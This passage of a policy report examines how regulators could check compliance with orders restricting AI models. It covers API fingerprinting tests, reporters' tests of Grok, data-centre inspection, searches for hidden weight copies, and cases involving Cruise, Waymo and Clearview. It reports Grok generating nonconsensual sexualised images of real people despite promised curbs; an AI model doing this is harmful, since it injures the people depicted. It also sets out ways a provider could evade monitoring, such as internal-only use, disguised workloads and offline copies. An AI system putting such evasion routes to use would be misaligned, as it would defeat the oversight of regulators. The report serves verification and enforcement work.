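| Model equality testing | Answers from a reference copy | Median of 77% for quantised or watermarked versions | Set at 5% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights | 86–90% for hidden jailbreak instructions; 5–13% for 8-bit versions | Set at 5%; 6–9% when only the chip differed |
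| Knowledge-boundary fingerprints | The developer's official API | All 155 substitutions | 0 of 16, then 0 of 28 in September 2026 |
| Single-token distributions | Answers from a reference copy | 92.7% with all 40 kinds of question | 7.3% |
| *API-TAIL* | The weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 set-ups where a tenth of answers came from another model | At most 6.9% at any of 26 honest services |

The detection rates for the rank-based test are averages over services that used the altered model for anywhere from none to all of their answers.

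These tests go wrong mainly because honest services differ from one another. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompts and temperatures of honest services, model equality testing raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, and their own test raised none. Mei and colleagues adjusted model equality testing and the rank-based test to tolerate such differences, but with 200 requests, neither could then detect a service that took a tenth of its answers from another model. Both groups were promoting a rival test, but their results support the same conclusion. *API-TAIL* also flagged, in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones, a service that openly adds its own system prompt. With long answers, it almost never detected the substitution of one version of an older Qwen model for its successor.

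### Looking for a banned model instead of a cheap substitute

Researchers built all five tests to catch sellers who charge for an expensive model and supply a cheaper one. The buyer knows which model the service is supposed to run and checks for a mismatch. A regulator looking for a banned model would instead check whether a service using another name matches the banned model.

Failing to find a difference between two models is weak evidence that they are the same, especially with a small sample. Model equality testing distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the larger Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time, so a buyer using it would miss a quarter of swaps between the two. If a regulator banned the 70B model and treated "no difference found" as an alarm, a quarter of tests on a service lawfully running the 8B model would produce false accusations.

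A safer method is to measure the distance between two models and compare it with the distance between models known to be different. Bruckner does this on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Two samples from the same model were typically 0.14 apart, and samples from different models 0.46. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, so the test could not tell them apart. Bruckner presents this as a statistical result, not an accusation. No regulator had banned either model, but this is the closest published example of a test detecting a model offered under another name.

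The regulator also needs answers from the original model to compare with the service's answers. A buyer can collect them through the developer's official API, but only until the model is withdrawn. With Fable 5, a tester would have had only three days. After that, the tester would need whoever held the archived weights to run the prompts and hand over the answers, which could be done without releasing the model if the order allowed it. Regulators could avoid the problem by collecting a few hundred answers from every major model on the day of its release.

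A test that detects small changes to a model is useful to a buyer but can mislead a regulator. Gao and colleagues could usually detect further training of a Llama model after only 42 steps. If a company slightly updated a banned model and served it under a new name, the same test would classify it as a different model. Zhu and colleagues distinguish their kind of audit from fingerprinting meant to establish a model's origin, which should still work after further training. A regulator needs such fingerprinting, but heavy retraining can defeat it too. In Bruckner's data, one Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 resembled Qwen more than it resembled any Llama model.

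Even a correct match identifies only the underlying model, so a fingerprint designed to ignore system prompts and filters might not have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

A provider determined to avoid detection can weaken external tests, so a test that finds no violation does not prove compliance with an order.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a regulator tests 500 services, 5 of which are secretly running a banned model. The test flags 90% of the services that break the order and 1% of those that obey it.

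| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services breaking the order | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Services obeying it | about 5 | about 490 | 495 |

On average, the test would raise about 4.5 true alarms and 5 false ones. It is wrong about only 1% of the honest services, but there are so many of them that an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a service further, but not enough to conclude that it broke the order.

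With the error rates of the single-token test, the same search would produce about 36 false alarms and 4 or 5 true ones. Running a second test on the flagged services would help most if its errors had different causes. If both tests had a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors were unrelated, about 4 guilty services would fail both, and an honest service would fail both in only about one in 20 such searches. But an honest service with an unusual system prompt could easily cause false alarms on both tests.

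Using other information to narrow the search before testing can make an alarm more likely to be true. If customer complaints had reduced the list to ten services, five of them in violation, the first test would produce on average 4.5 true alarms and 0.05 false ones.

For the closer look, a regulator with legal powers could ask the service for its deployment records and the hash of the weights it has loaded. It could also require the service to answer some prompts with a known random seed, so that an examiner with the weights could try to reproduce the answers. *DiFR* (2025) explains that many different answers are consistent with a model's usual behavior, but fixing the seed makes the process nearly deterministic. This check can therefore be much stricter than any of the five tests, but it needs the company's cooperation.

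### Whether Grok stopped producing sexualised images

Testing behaviour is simpler in principle, because the tester doesn't have to know which model is running. The best public record concerns Grok. On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). An outsider could check a restriction order in the same way as this company's promise.

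Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the people in them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Grok sometimes complied even when told that the person had not consented, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the numbers for two rounds of tests.

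| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. They also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. All three declined, which shows that other companies' systems could detect that these requests should be refused.

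Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If the prompts are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in ten. Some requests also failed without being refused, because Grok returned an error, gave no response or produced a picture of somebody else. It described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Counting every failed request as a refusal would therefore have overstated how well the safeguards worked.

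The failures also do not show that X broke its exact promise. The Independent describes the changes as a block on sexualised images in public posts on X, with further limits in unspecified places where such images are illegal. Reuters found that Grok's public account was producing fewer of them, while the chatbot still made them on request. In a letter on 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images. The second round of tests came after that letter, but the reporters had not asked for full nudity or sex acts, so their results could not show whether the company was obeying the order.

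AI Forensics, a European non-profit, instead analysed the images Grok posted publicly. Its report *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of the images Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Some of that fall may reflect a change in who was requesting images, since X had limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. Before then, verified users had accounted for only 22% of the images.

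Users could still make sexualised images of people with Grok on 20 January. AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 conversations with the chatbot, and the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. A regulator who looked only at public posts on X would have seen a large improvement and missed the sexual content being produced elsewhere.

Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X's announcement. The European Commission, which had already ordered X to retain its documents about Grok, said it would assess the changes carefully.

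In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which reported on an investigation by WIRED. The images may have been old, so their presence alone does not show that Grok was still generating such material. WIRED also tested prompts on rival systems. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini rejected one and produced an image for another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

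### What a clean result would be worth

If an order forbids something completely, one confirmed failure shows that the restriction isn't fully working. A series of refusals is much weaker evidence that it is working. If a model gives a forbidden answer to an average of one in 1,000 requests, a tester would need to send 2,995 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. At a million of these requests a day, that model would give about 1,000 forbidden answers.

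The choice of prompts matters as much as the number. A regulator could fix a set of prompts in advance, run them before and after the restriction starts, and repeat them every month. The tests should cover every country where the order applies and every way of reaching the model, such as public posts, the website, the app and the API. Some prompts should remain secret so that the company can't prepare the model for them. The order also has to define the forbidden output precisely enough for two people looking at the same picture to agree on whether it is forbidden.

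Some restrictions are hard to test. The reporters could test with their own photographs, but in many countries it would be a crime for them to generate sexual images of a child, even to check a safeguard. To check that safeguard, a regulator would have to rely on official testers with legal permission or on the company's records.

### What no outside test can see

All of these methods depend on getting answers from the model. An outsider cannot test a model that only the company's own staff can reach, so a company could withdraw a model from the public, keep using it internally, and pass every test described here.

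Outside testers also cannot check whether a company still serves its private customers. A bank might have its own contract and its own address for sending requests, and a tester without the bank's password would not know that the service existed. An order that bars only certain people is also difficult to check, because the tester needs an account belonging to someone it excludes. If a company blocks foreign users, for example, an American tester can confirm that the model still works for Americans but not that it refuses everyone else.

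A stored copy of the weights produces no answers until someone runs it. Outside tests therefore cannot confirm that a company has deleted a model, or that it has kept one it was supposed to preserve.

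## Inspecting data centres and searching for undeclared copies

Inspectors inside a data centre can examine machines that outsiders can't reach, including those that only company staff use. If a regulator orders a company to stop all use of one model, and its inspectors have a legal right to enter, they can count chips, meter electricity, monitor the network and read logs. They must use this evidence to work out whether any machine still runs the forbidden model and whether the company has copies elsewhere.

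Most of the proposed methods come from research on international agreements, under which one country would check another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, but leaves unauthorised use of a finished model to future work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers both training and use, but only on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. One copy of a two-terabyte model needs about 11 chips, so checking compliance with an order on a single model takes far more precision than most of these methods offer.

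### Chips that are off and chips that are busy

An order to shut down a whole data centre would be the easiest to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a chip drawing no power can't contribute to a violation. An idle chip still draws some power, so the company would have to disconnect its chips, not just leave them idle. Inspectors could read the meter on each rack (a cabinet of servers), seal the disconnected power cables and leave cameras pointed at them. They would learn little about the company's technology beyond how much equipment it owns.

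A shutdown also stops useful work, and Scher and Thiergart consider it suitable only for emergencies or transitions. A restriction order usually covers one model and leaves the company free to run others on the same chips, so inspectors will find chips busy with lawful work. Two models of similar size and design would draw similar amounts of power, and two products built on one model, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would be almost impossible to tell apart with a power meter.

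Researchers have made more progress in distinguishing training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against companies that disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart warn that a company might make training look like ordinary use by slowing it 20%. Even a perfect classifier of this kind couldn't tell whether a data centre was answering requests with a forbidden model or a permitted one, because both are ordinary use.

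The same problem affects a method that Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising in the near term. It divides chips into groups of, for example, 128 and makes the connections between groups too slow for the groups to train a large model together. Those connections could still carry text, so a forbidden model could keep running inside one group and answering requests.

### Six checks on busy chips

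The table compares six checks inspectors could do while the chips are running. The readiness ratings draw on Ansari's 2026 review of 20 mechanisms and on work by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identities and seals | The listed chips are present, and nobody has opened or moved them | Number and type of chips | Inspectors can count chips now; a shared registry needs preparation |
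| Power and cooling | Roughly how much computing the chips do | The scale and timing of the company's work | Usable now for rough estimates; identifying particular work needs research |
| Cameras | Nobody has added, removed or tampered with equipment | The layout of the site | Standard equipment; giving inspectors access would be new |
| Network traffic | Large files have moved, or traffic doesn't fit the declared work | Possibly weights, prompts and code | Needs research and new equipment |
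| Workload logs | Which model each machine ran, according to the company | Projects, customers and methods | Ordinary logs exist; tamper-resistant ones need research |
| Re-running a sample of logged work | Logged answers match the declared model | Weights, prompts and code, unless a secure facility contains them | Possible in small trials; needs research for secret models |

Inspectors would start by comparing the chips' serial numbers with the company's list. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this could be ready within a year, and tamper-evident chips within one to five years. Wasil and colleagues compare such measures to the numbered seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers of uranium and plutonium. Although a seal can show that nobody has removed a container's contents, it can't show what a server is running, because an engineer can load a different model over the network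 without touching the case.

Power readings are better suited to checking totals. Inspectors can apply the earlier check for missing chip-hours to meter readings, looking for computing that the declared work doesn't explain. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The calculation is uncertain because a chip's useful output can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of its theoretical maximum, depending on the hardware, the software and the job.

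For example, suppose each chip can do at most 1,000 units of work an hour in theory. The meters show 10,000 hours of active chip time, and the company declares 4 million units of work. If its software reaches 40% of the maximum, or 400 units an hour, the declared work accounts for all 10,000 hours. If the software reaches 50%, the same work takes only 8,000 hours, leaving 2,000 unexplained. An uncertainty of ten percentage points could therefore hide a fifth of the chips' time. Running one copy of the forbidden model would take far less, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale use could go undetected within the margin of error.

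Cameras help show that the company hasn't swapped chips or bypassed the meters. Scher and Thiergart also suggest sending all equipment through monitored exits, as arms-control inspectors have done with missile parts. This works for racks of servers, but a drive that holds the weights can fit in a pocket, so guards would have to search people to find it.

Inspectors could get more detail by monitoring the network. A device called a network tap would copy some of the data passing between machines, and inspectors would check it against the declared work. Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap on a fast connection could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the tap would have to record samples or analyse the data immediately. If the company encrypts the traffic, inspectors would also need the keys to read it.

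A tap might also perform a rough version of the proofs of erasure discussed earlier. It would fill most of a server's memory with known data, such as the weights of a permitted model, and then check that the server can return that data. The company could still load the forbidden model after the check.

The logs become more useful when inspectors compare them with these physical measurements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside the AI chip that would do this automatically, and argues that a company would struggle to keep a complicated false account consistent across several kinds of data. If an honest company set off an alarm but didn't want to reveal its secret project, it could show that a harmless job sets off the same alarm. The paper also suggests that an AI model could review the logs on site, which would give the company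 some assurance that its secrets stayed there.

### Re-running logged work

None of these measurements directly identifies the model behind a particular answer. Inspectors can test that by repeating some of the logged work:

1. The company gives the inspectors a hash of the complete log, so that it can't change entries later.
2. The inspectors choose requests from the log at random.
3. For each one, the company supplies the prompt, the settings, the random seed and the declared version of the model.
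4. A computer that both sides trust runs the request again.
5. The inspectors compare the new output with the logged one.

As with the audit of customer accounts, if the forbidden model had produced 1% of the answers in the log, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them. *DiFR* explains that inspectors don't need to repeat everything, because a systematic fault will keep appearing in random samples.

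Rounding and batching can make an honest replay differ from the original. Baker and colleagues conclude that exact replay is feasible if the company records its random seeds, replays whole batches, and uses whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same total regardless of the order in which numbers are added.

The greater obstacle is secrecy. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that re-running works only if the checker has the weights, the readable prompt and the seed, and that a customer of a closed model never has all of these. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre where inspectors would supply and operate the computers, while guards the company trusts would control the surrounding room and search people as they leave. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. Only a short result, such as "match" or "no match", would leave the room.

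The checking computer must also be trustworthy, since an attacker who controlled it could approve false results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests using simple code that people can monitor closely, even if it runs slowly, and having independent teams run several checking servers.

Companies could make later checks easier by recording more while a model is in use. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a company publish a hash of its model when it launches a service and record the scores used to choose each token, at about one kilobyte per token. It considers the extra storage negligible because the company could delete the scores if no customer asked for an audit within a set time. A regulator might need them for longer. A service that produces a billion 500-token answers a day would generate 500 terabytes of scores daily, compared with 4 terabytes for the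 text logs in the earlier storage example.

A cryptographic proof could, in principle, show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary eight-chip server took to process the prompt. That system's proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so an honest company may be unable to produce a valid proof if its real service rounds differently. Security features inside the AI chips would be faster, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer. According to the paper, Google's and Amazon's own AI chips also lack these features.

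The company could still cheat even if the match is perfect. Baker and colleagues warn that it could report the same job twice, or claim that a job included pointless extra steps, to explain chip time it spent on something else. Inspectors can search for duplicates, but extra steps are harder to detect. The sample also can't include requests that the company never logged.

### What a random sample can miss

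Random checks can find the forbidden model only on racks that are on the list inspectors choose from. Suppose a company declares 1,000 racks and 10 of them secretly run the model. If inspectors check 100 of the declared racks at random, the probability that they miss all 10 is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × 898/998 and so on for ten terms, or about 35%. They have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. To reach 95%, they must check about 260 racks.

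| Racks checked | If 10 declared racks run the model | If 1 declared rack runs it | If it runs only at an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 10% | 0% |
| 260 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 950 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These figures are correct only if inspectors always recognise the forbidden model when they check the right rack. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding it by checking 100 racks falls from 65% to about 40%. The figures also depend on the company being unable to move the work to another rack during the visit. Inspectors should therefore keep their choice of racks secret until they are ready to check, and preferably check all the chosen racks at once.

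The company's declared list of racks is correct if each rack is running what the company says, and complete if the company has no other racks that could run the model. Checking a random sample of the listed racks tests whether the list is correct, but even checking all 1,000 can't show that it is complete.

Baker and colleagues divide the search for omissions into looking for undeclared work on known machines and looking for undeclared machines. A company that wants to cheat will choose whichever inspectors are less likely to find. If inspectors have a 95% chance of finding forbidden work at the declared site but a 5% chance of finding a secret site, a well-informed company faces a risk of only about 5%, and spending more on the declared site wouldn't change that.

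An order to delete a model also requires a complete list of stored copies. A copy on a disconnected drive uses no chip time, so inspectors can't find it through compute accounting.

### How nuclear inspectors checked South Africa

Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between correctness and completeness. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War that year, it discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site IAEA inspectors regularly visited. The agency then put much more effort into looking for undeclared activity.

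Other arms-control agreements offer models for inspecting data centres. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year, in which officials counted specific items such as the warheads on a missile. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at short notice. AI inspectors could similarly count chips and make short-notice visits after a tip.

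South Africa is the closest precedent for checking a shutdown after it has happened. It built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them in secret before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993. No international inspector had watched the dismantling, so the IAEA had to establish afterwards whether South Africa had declared all its weapons-grade uranium.

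The inspectors used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to reconstruct how much it could have produced. Enrichment divides natural uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and waste with less of it. The process doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount entering the plant must equal the amount in the product, the waste and the equipment. In an invented example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the operator can show 300 kilograms in the product and 400 in the waste, the inspectors have to explain the other 11. The difference could be a measurement error or a hidden stock.

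In South Africa, the early calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. After more work, the IAEA reported in 1993 that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium it had received, allowing for normal uncertainties, and that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. Its staff also interviewed people who had worked on the programme, visited the former weapons sites, and watched workers make the shafts for underground tests unusable.

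Officials had destroyed many documents about the weapons' design, but the plant's operating records survived. Without those records, it would have been much harder for the inspectors to judge whether the declaration was complete. An AI company's compute schedules and access logs could help inspectors in the same way, which is a reason to preserve them even if the company must delete the model.

### Why weights are harder to trace than uranium

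The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for weights. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, the chips can be counted, and each can run for at most 24 hours a day. Inspectors can therefore account for chip-hours much as they account for uranium, though less precisely. Existing chips are a weak point because companies have bought millions of them and, as Scher and Thiergart found in 2024, nobody was tracking them centrally.

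Weights have no such balance, because copying a model doesn't use up the original. The South African plant could make only as much weapons-grade uranium as its supply allowed, while a company with one copy of a model can make a thousand. Copying is also cheap. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which is large enough for the model in these examples. Copying leaves no radiation, waste or missing material, and someone could delete any file that records it or never create one.

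Ansari notes that unauthorised copying of frontier models is somewhat easier to detect than copying of smaller files because the models are so large. Their size helps with detection while the weights are crossing a monitored network, but not once they are stored on an offline drive.

Running a hidden copy takes too few chips and too little electricity to be conspicuous. Eleven chips at roughly one kilowatt each use about as much power as four kitchen ovens. Satellites with infrared cameras can help find large data centres, but they couldn't pick out a server room that small in an ordinary office building.

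### Looking for copies that nobody declared

Since inspectors can't search every drive, they have to look for records of the copying, or for people who know about it. A company can keep a register of where each copy is, who is responsible for it, and when it was deleted. Inspectors can then compare the register with the storage system's own logs. If the register lists six copies but the logs record seven full reads of the two-terabyte file, the company has to explain the seventh. It might have been a backup or a routine check of the file's hash. Without such an explanation, inspectors can find out who read the file and where the data went.

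These records miss copies made before logging began or from an unlogged backup. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. The company has to do this from the start, because it can't secure a copy that has already left.

Cloud companies' billing records, which examiners can use to check a withdrawal, can also help inspectors find machines running a hidden copy. Suppliers know who bought specialised equipment, and an audit of the AI company's accounts might uncover payments for a site it didn't declare. Such evidence is more likely to expose a large data centre than 11 chips rented through another firm. Ansari adds that a customer could split its work among several cloud companies, none of which would see all of it. Rental records don't normally show which model a customer ran.

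Whistleblowers can report both hidden machines and hidden drives. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from 2016, in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Baker and colleagues propose a programme designed for companies that might spy on their staff:

- Relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informer.
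- Every visit would last equally long.
- Employees could privately read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work, and report anything false.
- The two sides would agree in advance on which secrets employees may not disclose.

Inspectors could use the same visits to interview people who don't intend to report anything. An engineer who doesn't know about a hidden copy might still mention an undeclared server.

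Whistleblowing and interviews are less likely to expose a secret that few people know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and it would be hard to keep so many people quiet, but two or three could run a stored copy. Baker and colleagues doubt that either method would reliably detect use on such a small scale, and they expect fewer people to need to know as AI systems do more of the engineering.

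A search that finds nothing is still some evidence that a company has no undeclared copy. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that the company has one, and that their search would find it 60% of the time. If they find nothing, their estimate falls to about 4%. It can't reach zero unless the search is certain to find any copy that exists. The 60% figure would itself be a guess.

### When the weights are already public

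Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the copies. Ansari points out that nobody can recall or patch a published model, and that users can remove or forge information about its origin. They can also alter the weights, in which case a search for the original files' hashes will miss the altered copies.

Even a limited release can lead to copies that the developer cannot trace. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had shared them publicly on a file-sharing network with no central server. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it had no list of the people who had already downloaded them.

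A regulator can still order the developer to take down its download page, require known hosting sites to remove the files, and forbid cloud companies from selling access to the model. Inspectors can check each of these actions. They can't use the number of downloads to work out how many copies remain, because one user may download a file many times and another may share a single download with thousands of people. Even if all but one of the users who downloaded the model proved that they had deleted their files, the remaining user could publish it again.

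## What compliance checks on past orders found

Regulators have hardly ever used these methods on a restricted AI model, so most of the evidence on how well compliance checks work comes from orders about other products. The cases below concern robotaxis, a face-search company, software that screens job applicants, a social network and diesel cars. In most of them, a company or an official said there was no problem, and someone later found evidence that there was.

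### Cruise's crash report and its video

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled to the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a standing order that requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. A report due after one day must describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise's one-day report left out the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise staff had spoken to NHTSA by video call that morning without mentioning it.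 They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Later that day they gave NHTSA a copy of the video that included that part. Cruise filed a further report ten days after the crash and did not correct the omission.

Within a day of the crash, Cruise had given NHTSA a video that showed what the report left out. Anyone who read the report and then watched the whole video could have seen the omission.

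California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, took longer to get the same evidence. The DMV wrote that Cruise had shown it footage ending when the taxi first stopped, and that it had learned of the taxi's later movement from another government agency. It received the longer video on 13 October 2023 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video.

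Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost both its permit to offer rides and its permit to test without a driver. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500. In November 2024, 13 months after the crash, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors suspended the charge for three years but can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. The payments came to about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the loss of the company's California business.

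Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself thoroughly and publishing the findings, which it did after learning that the government had opened an investigation. A regulator can therefore get a full account from a company that has misled it, but in this case the regulator had to find the omission first.

### Waymo's bar from California freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department acted because three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day.

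A breach of this order would be much easier to see than one of an order about an AI model. Freeways have police, cameras and thousands of other drivers, and video of the incident with the patrol cars spread widely on social media within days. But the department attached the bar to Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A Waymo with a person at the wheel may therefore still be legal on a freeway, so a witness would have to notice whether the driver's seat was empty.

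The DMV also has newer tools. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let police send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Companies must also report miles traveled, system failures and hard braking. The department has not explained publicly how it is monitoring the freeway ban. The most complete evidence would be Waymo's own record of where each car went, which officials could compare with police notices and passengers' receipts.

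News coverage up to the end of November mentions no breach. Waymo had also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, so it had no freeway service elsewhere to extend into California.

Waymo's earlier repairs had a worse record. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, lists 13 occasions in April and May when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June, and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software, so an inspector checking for the update would have found it installed.

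The cars kept entering closed lanes. Waymo's next recall notice lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and at the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

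Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo made another software change on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. It is unclear how soon that change failed, because the DMV dates an incident with three cars to 5 November, while the recall notice dates one to 9 November. If these were separate incidents, cars entered closed lanes again three days after the change. If they were the same incident and the DMV's date is correct, the incident happened before the change and can't be evidence against it.

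In a similar case, NHTSA is investigating whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from driving past school buses whose red lights were flashing. The cars committed most of these violations after the date on which Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence because cameras on its buses recorded cars that passed illegally.

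Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the freeway bar is lifted, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A short trial probably won't be enough, because the published incidents include none in the 14 weeks between 25 June and 1 October, and then 11 in about six weeks. A regulator who tested the cars in July and August could have concluded that the repair worked. Something may have changed in the autumn, such as the software, the routes or the amount of roadwork.

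### Clearview AI's unanswered order

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of people from websites and lets police forces search them by face. On 17 October 2022 the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had. EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) explains that Clearview had two months to comply and to prove to the CNIL that it had, but the company sent no proof.

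On 13 April 2023, about four months after the deadline, the CNIL decided that Clearview had not complied and imposed a further €5.2 million penalty. The missing proof was sufficient evidence, so the CNIL did not have to find a server in the United States or establish that a particular photograph still existed. The original order had set a penalty of €100,000 a day, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*, so the sum equals 52 days of penalties, or roughly half of the time since the deadline.

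A regulator that orders an AI company to delete a model could use the same technique, and the FTC's model-deletion orders required the companies to confirm deletion. The technique works well for establishing a breach of the order, but it does not show what the company did with the data and can't make anyone pay a penalty. In May 2023, a CNIL spokesperson confirmed that Clearview had paid none of the penalties, according to a TechCrunch article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Clearview denied that EU law applied to its business.

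Other authorities had similar trouble. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024, threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued, and said it would examine whether the company's directors could be personally liable. The British regulator fined Clearview and ordered it to delete data in 2022, then spent years in court over whether it had jurisdiction. A tribunal ruled against the regulator in 2023, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

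Clearview could resist European regulators because it had few assets in Europe for them to seize. Regulators can more easily act against local customers, as Sweden's data-protection authority did in 2021 when it fined the Swedish police for using the service. A European regulator with a similar dispute over an AI model might have more success checking the businesses that use the model, although this would stop only its use in Europe.

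### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

The New York State Comptroller audited that enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the city had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

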